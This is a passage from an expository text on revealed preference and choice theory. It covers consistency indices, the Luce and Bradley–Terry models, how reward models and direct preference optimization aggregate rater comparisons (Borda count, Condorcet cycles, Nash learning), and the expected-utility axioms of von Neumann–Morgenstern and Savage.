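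This matters for the proposal in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) to use the efficiency index in training AI systems. Designers would give a system many invented budget problems and penalize it by one minus the index of its answers. Nobody would have to label the correct answers, and researchers have already run similar tests on language models. Exact ties almost never occur if the designers draw prices at random from a continuous range. Money pump indices are positive whenever the axiom fails, but they can jump after a tiny change in the choices, which makes them less convenient as a penalty.

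### What an efficiency index of 0.8 means

Many empirical studies take an index of 0.8 to mean that a person wastes 20% of her income. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste only makes sense relative to a goal that she could have achieved for less. The goal cannot be the utility that her choices maximize, because they do not maximize any utility.

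The index also doesn't measure how much Ines could have saved by buying the same bundles at different times. Her saving would have been 20%, since the two bundles would have cost €16 instead of €20, and this happens to match her index of 0.8. In one of Echenique's examples, the index is also 0.8, but swapping the times at which the two bundles were bought would save 35%.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend a more careful interpretation. Whatever well-behaved utility function we attribute to Ines, she could have reached the same utility for about 20% less on at least one occasion, and for some utility function she never overspends by more than about 20%. Echenique accepts this wording, citing an earlier version of their note, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that she wastes a fifth of her income.

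His other objection concerns comparisons between people. Suppose Alice and Bob each have the same two conflicting sets of preferences. Alice follows one in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Alice seems much more consistent, yet with the prices in Echenique's example both have an index of 0.8, because repeating the same violation doesn't lower the index. The largest consistent subset does distinguish them, since it contains nine of Alice's ten choices and only five of Bob's. The efficiency index therefore measures reasonably well how far budgets must shrink to remove the violations, but is a poor guide to how often someone is inconsistent.

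### How consistent people are

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) used the efficiency index in a large experiment on the quality of people's decisions. The participants were 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue account and a red account by choosing a position on a line. The slope of the line worked like a price, determining how many points in one account the participant gave up for a point in the other. The computer then picked one account, each with a 50% chance, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, each participant received €0.25 for every point that counted in one randomly selected round.

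The average index was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for simulated participants who chose at random. Choi and colleagues found no violations for 269 people, and 534 people scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian had suggested. However, there is no natural cut-off for being close enough to consistent.

Average scores were 3.3 percentage points lower for people on low incomes than for those on high incomes, and 5.1 points lower for older people than for younger ones. Choi and colleagues also found that households had 15–19% more wealth when the person mainly responsible for their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. Adding further controls, such as past income, made little difference. This correlation does not establish that consistent choices made these households richer.

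A perfect score doesn't guarantee sensible choices. Someone who always puts every point in the blue account has an index of 1, because the choices fit an ordering that values only blue points. But when blue points are more expensive, putting everything in the red account would give the same chance of winning a larger prize. To detect such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped. Since the accounts were equally likely to pay out, a person who cared only about the possible winnings should have remained consistent. The average index fell to 0.733. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* points out that consistency doesn't require reasoning.

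### Tests that almost anyone would pass

A good score is informative only if careless choices would probably have earned a worse one. If every price falls between two shopping trips while the budget stays the same, the shopper can afford everything on the second trip that she could on the first. If she spends her whole budget each time, her two purchases cannot violate the axiom. A useful test needs budgets that cross, so that each includes some bundles the other excludes. The Dutch experiment was a useful test, since every simulated random participant violated the axiom at least once.

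Adding goods makes the test weaker, although it makes the shopper's problem harder. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with two budgets and two goods in which 82% of the possible pairs of purchases satisfy the generalized axiom. Adding a third good raises this to 95%. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible choices that violate the axiom shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows, provided relative prices continue to vary and don't become too extreme.

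Any cycle must include a bundle that was affordable on another occasion when goods were, on average, more expensive relative to the budget. Such a bundle must be weighted towards the few goods that were cheaper on that occasion. With many goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread spending too evenly to produce such a bundle, just as most long series of coin tosses are close to half heads.

The effect is large with realistic prices. Crawford and Tian simulated random shoppers using the variation in prices that 2,100 households in Denver paid for groceries. With ten purchases, more than 90% of possible choices passed once there were nine goods. Even with fifty purchases, 95% passed at twenty goods. Extending the design of the Dutch experiment to twenty goods lowered the pass rate to 60%, which is still high enough to make a pass weak evidence of consistency. Real shoppers don't divide their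 budgets at random, though, and most of the 494 American households did fail.

The test becomes stricter if we assume that people rank goods within separate groups, such as food and travel, and check each group as well as the whole. With 24 goods and ten purchases, almost every random shopper passes the ordinary test. If the goods are divided into six groups of four, no more than 7% pass the stricter one. But someone who fails the stricter test may still be consistent and just not think of goods in those groups.

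### Training a forecasting model on consistent purchases

The generalized axiom can also help predict choices, even for people who violate it. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) used it to generate training data for Chronos-2, an Amazon forecasting model already trained on many kinds of time series. They chose this approach partly because Nitsch and colleagues (2022) had found that consistency scores depend heavily on how researchers measure them.

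Aguiar and Kashaev simulated 50,000 shoppers, each making 50 purchases of three goods. For each purchase, the program drew random divisions of the budget until it found one that kept the shopper's history consistent with the axiom. By Afriat's theorem, each such history has a utility function that explains it, so they did not have to assume a particular form for the function. They then added a small set of parameters to Chronos-2 and trained them on these histories.

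The test data came from 154 people who had each made 50 choices in an earlier investment experiment. Only 20 of them satisfied the axiom throughout. The model received a person's first 35 choices and the upcoming prices, and predicted what the person would choose next. Compared with the original Chronos-2, the extra training reduced the error by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next five, ten or fifteen. Over ten choices, the predictions improved for 121 people and got worse for 33. Predictions tended to be more accurate for people with a higher efficiency index, but the index did not reliably predict who would benefit from the new model.

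It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the axiom itself. Aguiar and Kashaev compared their model with the original one and with random guesses, but not with a version trained on simulated shoppers who violate the axiom. Even shoppers who divide their budgets at random spend exactly what they have and, on average, buy less of a good when its price rises, so a model could learn both patterns from inconsistent shoppers too.

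## From noisy comparisons to scores and reward models

The methods so far assume that every choice comes from one fixed ranking. Suppose that on forty occasions only the train and the flight were available, and Ines took the train thirty times and the flight ten times. A ranking can fit this only by treating the two trips as equally good, which ignores that she took the train three times as often. To use the frequencies, an observer needs a model of how likely she is to choose each trip from each menu.

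### The Luce rule

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed the *constant-ratio condition*, under which the odds of choosing x over y do not depend on what else is on the menu. If Ines is three times as likely to take the train as the flight when only those two are on sale, she is still three times as likely to take the train as the flight when a coach is also on sale. Many writers call this condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a name sometimes also used for contraction consistency, which is a different condition.

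The condition determines a formula. Suppose Ines has some chance of choosing every option, and let v(x) be the probability that she chooses x from the full set. On any smaller menu, the odds between two remaining options must still be v(x) to v(y). The probabilities on that menu are therefore proportional to the v's, and because they must add up to 1,

P(x from menu A) = v(x) / (the sum of v over everything in A).

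Under the *Luce rule*, if Ines chooses the train, flight and coach with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, then when only the train and flight are available, she chooses the train with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

With two options, it is convenient to write v(x) as e^u(x), where u is a utility. The rule then becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))).

The utility difference is the logarithm of the odds. The Elo system for rating chess players works in much the same way.

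The Bradley–Terry model requires more than a consistent ordering. If x beats y 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. If y also beats z 75% of the time, the odds of x over z must be 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, so x must beat z 90% of the time. A chooser who picked x over z only 80% of the time would still favour x over y and y over z, but no Bradley–Terry utilities would fit all three percentages.

### Random utility

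The same formula follows from a *random utility* model, which explains the variation in choices. Each option has a fixed utility, but a random error raises or lowers it on each occasion, and the person picks the option with the highest total. In the lecture slides *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo traces the approach to Louis Thurstone's research on food preferences in the 1920s and to the economist Daniel McFadden, who used it to predict demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's new rail system before it opened.

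Ines picks x over y when u(x) plus the error on x is greater than u(y) plus the error on y. If the errors are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, then the difference between two errors follows a logistic curve, which gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. With more than two options, the same assumptions give the Luce rule. Normally distributed errors give Thurstone's model, whose probabilities are similar but have no simple formula. The errors can represent moods, lapses of attention or circumstances missing from the log, such as the weather. They cannot represent a mistake that Ines makes in the same direction every time, because that would become part of her utility in the model.

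Even unlimited data cannot determine the zero point or scale of the utilities. Adding 5 to every utility changes no difference between them, and so no choice probability. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that the best-fitting utilities become unique once an analyst fixes the value of one reference option. This uniqueness assumes errors of a standard size, because multiplying every utility and every error by ten also leaves the choices unchanged. The data therefore cannot separate strong preferences from low noise. If Ines's fitted utility gap between train and flight is twice her colleague's, she may care more about the difference, or she may choose more carefully.

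The size of the gap between two scores is meaningful, unlike in an ordinal utility function, but it measures how reliably people choose one option over the other. Almost everyone offered €10 or €9 takes the €10, so the fitted gap is very large, even though one euro matters little to most of them. If nobody ever takes the €9, no finite gap fits the data best, and analysts have to add a penalty on large scores to get a finite estimate.

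### The red bus and the blue bus

The standard counterexample to the constant-ratio condition concerns a commuter who is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, which the commuter doesn't care about. The condition keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1, and the odds between the two buses are also 1 to 1, so the model predicts that the commuter drives only a third of the time. A real commuter would presumably still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

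The prediction goes wrong because the model treats the errors as independent, but rain at the bus stop makes both buses less attractive at once. Koyejo suggests drawing the errors from a joint normal distribution that allows such correlations, but analysts then have more parameters to estimate and generally need more data. The commuter doesn't violate contraction consistency, since each morning he takes the option with the highest utility that morning.

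### How a reward model works

Developers of language models use the Bradley–Terry model to turn people's judgments into a training signal. Suppose the company behind Ines's booking assistant wants it to give better replies. It collects travellers' requests, has the language model write two replies to each, and asks raters which reply they prefer. It then trains a *reward model*, usually a neural network, that takes a request and a reply x and outputs a single score r(x). For each comparison in which raters preferred x to y, the training procedure adds a penalty of

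log(1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))),

and it adjusts the network to make the total as small as possible. The penalty is small if x already scores much higher than y and large if y scores higher. Minimizing the total gives the scores under which the raters' answers would have been most probable, if the Bradley–Terry model were true.

The company then trains the language model to write replies with high scores, usually by reinforcement learning. It subtracts a second penalty, β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, because a reward model is unreliable about replies unlike those the raters saw. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(r(x)/β) and rescales so the probabilities add to 1. If raters preferred x to y 75% of the time, the scores differ by log 3. With β = 1, training triples the odds of producing x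 instead of y. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Mild disagreement among raters can therefore disappear almost entirely from the assistant's replies.

Designers assume an ordering when they have the reward model output one number per reply. The ordering of numbers is complete and transitive, so the scores rank all possible replies to each request, whatever the raters said. The logistic formula adds the stronger requirement about odds, and fitting one set of scores to all raters treats their disagreement as noise around a shared ranking.

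Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, makes the same assumptions. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO's inventors rearranged the formula for the ideal language model to solve for a reply's score. The score is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has made the reply more likely, plus a constant that cancels in any comparison. Developers can then fit the language model directly to the comparisons without training a separate reward model, but each reply still has an implicit score.

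### When raters disagree

Suppose three raters rank three replies, from best to worst, as x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. Social choice theorists call this a *Condorcet cycle*.

No scores fit these majorities exactly. The log-odds of a two-thirds majority are log 2, so the three score differences around the cycle would have to add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. Because each reply wins half of its comparisons, the best fit gives all three the same score. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, just as it would if all three raters were indifferent.

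Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that scores can match the majority preference on every pair exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. They also show that if at least three raters draw their rankings at random from a probability model related to Luce's, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This result depends on the random draws, and raters applying a shared standard, such as whether a reply gives the right departure time, may agree much more than such a model implies. However, *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes pooled human judgments, and those of language models acting as judges, as routinely intransitive.

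### Pooled scores follow the Borda count

When raters disagree, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate against the others. This is the ranking given by the *Borda count*, a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for reward models, building on results that go back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on chess tournaments. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score.

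*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, the derivative of the total penalty with respect to each score is zero. This means that, for each response, the average win rate the model predicts equals the average win rate in the data. The predicted rate for x is the average, over all responses z, of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(z))). This is the same increasing function of r(x) for every response, so a response has a higher score exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

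*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rule with five people's rankings of three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 comparisons (five against green and two against blue), blue wins 6 and green wins 2. Red therefore gets the highest score, although three of the five people rank blue first. Some would defend this outcome, since nobody ranks red last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those with intense but narrower support, and mention the common complaint that it rewards blandness.

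The result also depends on which responses the raters compare. If they had compared only red and blue, blue would have won by three votes to two and received the higher score. So the procedure picks red from all three colours but blue from red and blue alone, which violates contraction consistency in the same way as Rubinstein and Salant's robot. Each fitted reward model contains an ordering, but no single ordering explains the results when models are fitted on different sets of responses.

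This matters for language models because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Adding near-copies of green would give red more easy wins and widen its lead over blue. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, so that near-copies barely affect the scores. The drawback is that someone has to decide how to measure similarity between responses.

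Borda scores also don't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users a little and harms the poorer ones a lot. More comparisons of the same kind would not solve this. Halpern and colleagues point out that with one comparison per rater, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under some conditions, asking each rater for two comparisons is enough to distinguish the two populations.

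Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. When they trained such a model on a mixture of comparisons, some about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, it detected that the two criteria conflicted. Penalizing responses with a wide range of scores also made the model much less likely to prefer harmful replies that a user had tricked a chatbot into giving. Designers still have to decide how heavily to penalize disagreement, and in doing so they choose whose view prevails.

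Raters can also gain by lying. If the three people who like blue best pretended to like red least, blue would still win 6 comparisons, but green would win 5 and red only 4, so blue would come first. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that two procedures remove this incentive, provided each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Designers can hold a separate vote on each decision the system will face, or pick one person at random and follow that person's preferences, ignoring everyone else's.

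### What the axioms allow

Borda satisfies *unanimity*, meaning that if every rater prefers x to y, x gets the higher score. It fails *majority consistency*, which requires the scores to follow the majority's preferences whenever these form a ranking. In the colour example, they form the ranking blue, red, green.

A real reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen, so its scores cannot each be set freely. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that score each response with a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. Such a model can score one response above another even when every rater prefers the other.

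Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why with an example of one rater and three responses. Response a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.01, 0.01). The rater weights the features 0.5 and 1, which gives scores of 0.5 for a, 0.005 for c and 0 for b. A weighted sum is fitted to the rater's choices, with a limit on the overall size of the weights. The first feature separates a from the other two by about 1, while b and c differ by only 0.01 on each feature, so the best fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature. Response c then scores about −0.01, below b, although the only rater prefers c. With several raters, an explicit limit is unnecessary, because large weights increase the loss when raters disagree.

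Hollender and Kraiczy also proved that more flexible scoring formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree, do not solve the problem. Small neural networks of any fixed width can also violate unanimity. Changing the data helps more. If the differences between compared responses are equally large and point in all directions equally often, a weighted sum satisfies unanimity under suitable assumptions, but majority consistency can still fail.

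| How the scores are determined | Unanimity guaranteed? | Majority consistency guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fitting, any score for each response | Yes | No |
| Standard fitting, weighted sum of features | No | No |
| Standard fitting, polynomial of fixed degree | No | No |
| Standard fitting, weighted sum, evenly spread comparisons | Yes, under suitable assumptions | No |
| Special voting rule by Ge and colleagues | Yes, if a weighted sum describes every rater | Yes, on the same condition |
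| Weighted sum plus a separate adjustment for each response | Yes | Yes |

The last row is the method from *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026), which looks for the smallest total adjustment that makes the scores satisfy both axioms. The method needs no assumptions about the raters, but the adjustments exist only for responses they have compared, so a company would have to score new responses with the weighted sum alone. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a version that also discourages errors in the weighted sum. On one set of real comparisons, this version violated the axioms 16.12% less often than standard fitting.

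These theorems show that failures are possible, but give little indication of how often they occur in practice. Developers often train the features along with the scores, which gives a reward model more freedom than a fixed list of features allows. Large groups of raters are also seldom unanimous. But the voters Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind are the written principles that some companies use to judge responses. With only a few principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, one response may well be better than another on all of them, and a reward model that scored it lower would be hard to defend.

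### Learning without a single ranking

A model that evaluates two responses together can represent a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed the *general preference model*, which gives each response a vector instead of a score. In its simplest version, the vector is a point on a circle, and the log-odds that x beats y are proportional to the sine of the angle from y to x. Three points spaced 120 degrees apart each beat the next, because the sine of 120 degrees is about 0.87. Multiplying this by 0.8 gives log-odds of 0.69, which almost exactly reproduces the two-thirds majorities of the three raters. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the full version, which combines several such circles and learns how much weight to give each one for a given prompt. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that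 the Bradley–Terry model is the special case of pairwise modelling in which a pair's log-odds are the difference between two separate scores.

The drawback is that there may no longer be a best response for the language model to learn. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces that goal with a game. Two language models answer the same prompt, and a preference model estimates the probability that a random rater would prefer the first answer. The goal of training is a language model whose answers win at least half the time on average against those of any opponent. Such a model always exists in theory, for the same reason that nobody can beat a rock–paper–scissors player who picks at random, on average. In the example of the three raters whose preferences together form a cycle, this model gives x, y and z a third of the time each.

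Munos and colleagues argue that this target is also more stable. Suppose 34% of raters rank the replies x, y, z, and 33% hold each of the other two rankings. By the Borda count x is slightly ahead, so a language model that maximized the score would always answer x. If one rater in a hundred moved from the first group to the second, the model would always answer y. The game's solution gives x and z 34% of the time each and y 32% in the first case, and it hardly changes in the second.

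Nash learning doesn't always protect minorities, though. Liu and colleagues prove that the solution mixes responses only if no response beats every other by majority. In the colour example, blue beats every other colour, so the language model would always answer blue, which two of the five people rank last. Welfare provides a better argument for Nash learning. Halpern and colleagues report that, among methods that use only anonymous comparisons, it has nearly the smallest possible worst-case loss in average utility when raters' choices respond sharply to differences in utility. Under the same conditions, the worst-case loss from picking the response with the highest fitted score is at least about twice as large.

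These benefits come with practical drawbacks. Training needs an opponent and a judgment on pairs of answers, and a user who asks the same question twice may get different answers by design. That may suit a request for an opinion, but Ines would probably not want her assistant to choose a booking at random. Training methods also usually penalize moving away from the original model. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that this penalty biases the result away from the solution of the original game. They prove that one algorithm reaches the unbiased solution without the penalty, but only if some solution gives every possible response a positive probability.

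### Finer descriptions reveal more cycles

Whether a cycle appears depends on how the model represents the responses. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, set aside the error that would remain even with perfect knowledge of the raters' probabilities and split the rest of a reward model's error into two parts. The *embedding loss* arises when the model's features don't distinguish two responses that raters can tell apart. The *agreement cost* arises when no scores fit the preferences that the features still capture.

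In their example, three responses described by two yes-or-no features form the two-thirds cycle. With only the first feature, the model cannot distinguish x from z, so the cycle disappears and all the error is embedding loss. With both features, it can distinguish all three responses, but no scores fit the cycle, so all the error is agreement cost. Dong and colleagues prove that, as features become finer, a lower bound on embedding loss falls while a lower bound on agreement cost rises. They measured both on comparisons of jokes, types of sushi and chatbot replies, and report that the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They also show that training the features and the scores together is not guaranteed to find that level.

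Finer features don't necessarily make the best possible reward model worse. If the finer description keeps everything in the coarser one, a model can give the same scores as before without using the extra detail. In the three-response example, the best model predicts an even split on every pair with either set of features, so the total error is the same. If the total rises with finer features, the cause must be how the scores are fitted or limits on which scores are allowed. A developer who coarsened the features to remove a cycle would hide the raters' disagreement without predicting their choices any better.

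## Ranking gambles and courses of action

A ranking of outcomes is enough for Ines to choose only if she knows which outcome each option will bring. Suppose she likes the train best, then the flight, then the coach. The train has sold out, but she can join its waiting list and take the coach if no seat comes up, or she can book the flight now. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 10, 2 and 1. With a 40% chance of a seat, the waiting list averages 1.8 on the first set of scores, below the flight's 2, and 4.6 on the second, above it. The ranking gives no reason to use one set rather than the other, so an assistant also has to know how she ranks the gambles.

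### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a ranking of gambles with known probabilities amounts to ranking them by an average. Write pA + (1 − p)C for a gamble that gives A with probability p and otherwise C, where A and C may themselves be gambles. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, list four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to gambles. The other two are new:

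- **Independence:** A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then for some p the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if some utility function ranks gambles by *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

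Bowling and colleagues explain independence with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. Heads wins an apple on the first coin and a banana on the second, while tails wins chocolate on both. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads, because tails wins the same prize on either coin. Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse any chance of it, however small, in exchange for a likely improvement.

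To build the scale, the assistant gives the train a utility of 1 and the coach 0. It then looks for the chance of a seat that would make the waiting list exactly as good as the flight to Ines. It can find this by repeatedly halving the range, offering her a 50% chance, then 25% if she accepts, and so on. If she is indifferent at 30%, the flight has a utility of 0.3.

We can predict her other choices from these numbers because independence lets us replace the flight with the gamble she likes equally well, a 30% chance of the train and a 70% chance of the coach. An even chance of the train or the flight is therefore as good to her as a 65% chance of the train and a 35% chance of the coach. Any gamble over the three trips can be reduced in this way to a gamble between the train and the coach. The chance of the train in that gamble is the original gamble's expected utility, and she prefers the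 gamble with the higher chance.

As with temperature, the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so 20, 50 and 120 would work as well as 0, 0.3 and 1. But on every such scale, the gap between the train and the flight is 7/3 times the gap between the flight and the coach. These gaps describe the risks Ines would take and need not match how strongly she feels. They also differ from the gaps between a reward model's scores, which measure how reliably people choose one option over another.

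### The Allais and common ratio patterns

Suppose Ines can choose between €3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of €4,000, and takes the certain money. She then chooses between a 25% chance of €3,000 and a 20% chance of €4,000, and takes the 20% chance. Many people choose this way. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published an experiment in 1979 that used the same numbers in Israeli pounds, and 80% of respondents took the certain sum while 65% took the 20% chance.

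No utility function fits both choices. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). The second implies that 0.25 × u(3,000) is less than 0.2 × u(4,000), and dividing both sides by 0.25 gives the opposite inequality. The second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into both options, so independence requires the same choice in both. Economists call this the *common ratio* pattern, because both chances of winning shrink in the same proportion.

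In Maurice Allais's 1953 example, people choose between a certain million and a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. Both options include an 89% chance of a million. If that shared chance pays nothing instead, the choice is between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize.

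One defence of these choices is that certainty is a property of a whole gamble, so it is missed when options are compared one possible result at a time, as independence requires. Someone with a single chance at life-changing money may care about the worst that could happen as well as the average, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of rational choice that allows this. Another defence is that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than winning nothing in a gamble that was unlikely to pay out, because it brings regret. If so, describing the outcomes in more detail removes the violation, as it did for the diner who ordered steak tartare. As in that case, though, adding detail risks explaining away any choice.

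Ordinary instructions can also violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show for goals with a limit on an average. Suppose Ines's employer wants the fastest travel for an average fare of at most €100. The flight takes 4 hours and costs €150, the train takes 7 hours and costs €100, and the coach takes 12 hours and costs €50. The employer prefers the train to the flight, which exceeds the limit. But when each is mixed half and half with the coach, both mixtures meet the limit, and the employer prefers the one with the flight because it averages 8 hours rather than 9.5. This reversal violates independence, though the employer's policy doesn't seem confused.

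Bowling and colleagues answer the psychological evidence by distinguishing a person's goals from their behaviour in pursuing them. People who choose as Allais described may have consistent goals but pursue them badly. This explanation is possible for those people, but it does not cover the employer's limit, which is part of the goal itself. Whether violating independence exposes an agent to losses is a separate question.

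### Recovering beliefs and utilities together

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities, such as Ines's risk of a rail strike. He did this by ranking *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. For example, buying a non-refundable train ticket gives a cheap trip if there is no strike and a lost fare if there is one. As *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) summarizes his theorem, anyone whose ranking of all conceivable acts satisfies seven axioms behaves as if maximizing expected utility, using their own probabilities.

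The beliefs are inferred from bets with equal prizes. If Ines would rather have €50 in the event of a strike than €50 in the event of snow, she must think a strike more likely. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) describes how Savage used such two-outcome acts to rank events, with an axiom ensuring that the size of the prize doesn't affect the ranking. Comparisons with a fair coin can turn this ranking into numbers. If she would rather bet on a strike than on two heads in a row, but would rather bet on a single head than on a strike, her probability for a strike lies between 25% and 50%. Bets on longer series of tosses narrow the range. Once every event has a probability, acts can be treated as ordinary gambles, and her utilities can be derived as before.

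Savage's counterpart to independence is the *sure-thing principle*. According to *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015), this means that outcomes that occur whichever act the agent chooses should not affect the agent's preference. Daniel Ellsberg challenged the principle in 1961 with bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Many people prefer to bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls over an urn with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. No probabilities are consistent with these preferences, because red and black in the unknown urn, although they must sum to one, would each need a probability below one half.

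The method also assumes that money is worth the same in every state. If a strike would leave Ines paying for a hotel, she might bet on a strike even if she thought snow was more likely, because she would need the €50 more in a strike.

### Echenique and Saito's test

No observer can record a ranking of every conceivable act. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) gives a condition that applies to a finite list of purchases. The buyer divides a budget among claims that each pay €1 if a particular state occurs. The observer sees the prices and quantities, and uses the condition to test whether one fixed belief about the states and one utility function for money could explain all the purchases. The function must be concave, meaning that an extra euro is never worth more to the buyer when they have more money.

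In an online appendix, Echenique and Saito (2014) give an example of how purchases can fail. The two states are a strike and no strike.

| | Price of a strike claim | Price of a no-strike claim | Strike claims bought | No-strike claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | €3 | €2 | 2 | 1 |
| Second purchase | €1 | €1 | 3 | 4 |

A buyer who maximizes expected utility divides the budget so that the last euro spent on each claim adds the same expected utility. On the first purchase, Ines buys more strike claims although they cost 1.5 times as much, so she must think a strike at least 1.5 times as likely as no strike. On the second, the prices are equal and she buys more no-strike claims, so she must think a strike no more likely than no strike. No single belief fits both purchases, so expected utility with a fixed belief and a concave utility function cannot explain them. Some ordering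 does explain them, because they satisfy the generalized axiom. The second bundle would have cost €17 on the first occasion, when she spent only €8.

The general test compares payoffs in pairs, with the larger one first. The observer may combine any pairs, as long as each state and each purchase appears first as often as second. For each pair, the observer divides the price of the first payoff by the price of the second, then multiplies these ratios together. The buyer's unknown beliefs, and the unknown value of an extra euro on each occasion, cancel out of the product. To pass the test, the product must never exceed 1. In the example, the pairs 2 and 1 from the first purchase and 4 and 3 from the second give 3/2 × 1/1 = 1.5, so the purchases fail. Echenique and Saito proved that purchases pass for every permitted combination exactly when a suitable belief and utility function exist, and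 that a computer can check this efficiently.

The test covers only money, and a buyer who enjoys some risks can fail it and still maximize expected utility. Ines's purchases would also make sense if money were worth more to her in one state than in the other.

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, ran the test on students in a laboratory and on a general sample of American adults, who bet on balls drawn from urns or on simulated share prices. Most participants satisfied the generalized axiom, but the vast majority failed the stricter test. They bought less of what was expensive, as the theory predicts, but not consistently enough to pass. Allowing for ambiguity aversion, by letting people hold several beliefs and judge each option by the belief least favorable to it, explained the choices of only one more participant.

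Andrews proposes a graded version for AI systems, which counts one payoff as larger than another only if it stays larger when multiplied by a common factor of at most 1. The score is the highest factor at which the choices pass. Ines would score 0.75, because at that factor her 4 claims no longer count as more than 3. Andrews also cautions that some people might want an AI system to be averse to ambiguity, so a perfect score is not obviously the right target.

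### Goals as sums of rewards

A booking assistant searches, holds a seat, asks Ines and then pays, so its designers need to rank *policies*, which are rules for what to do in each situation. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent receives a number called a *reward* after each step and learns a policy that makes the expected total high. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of every goal as maximizing the expected sum of such rewards.

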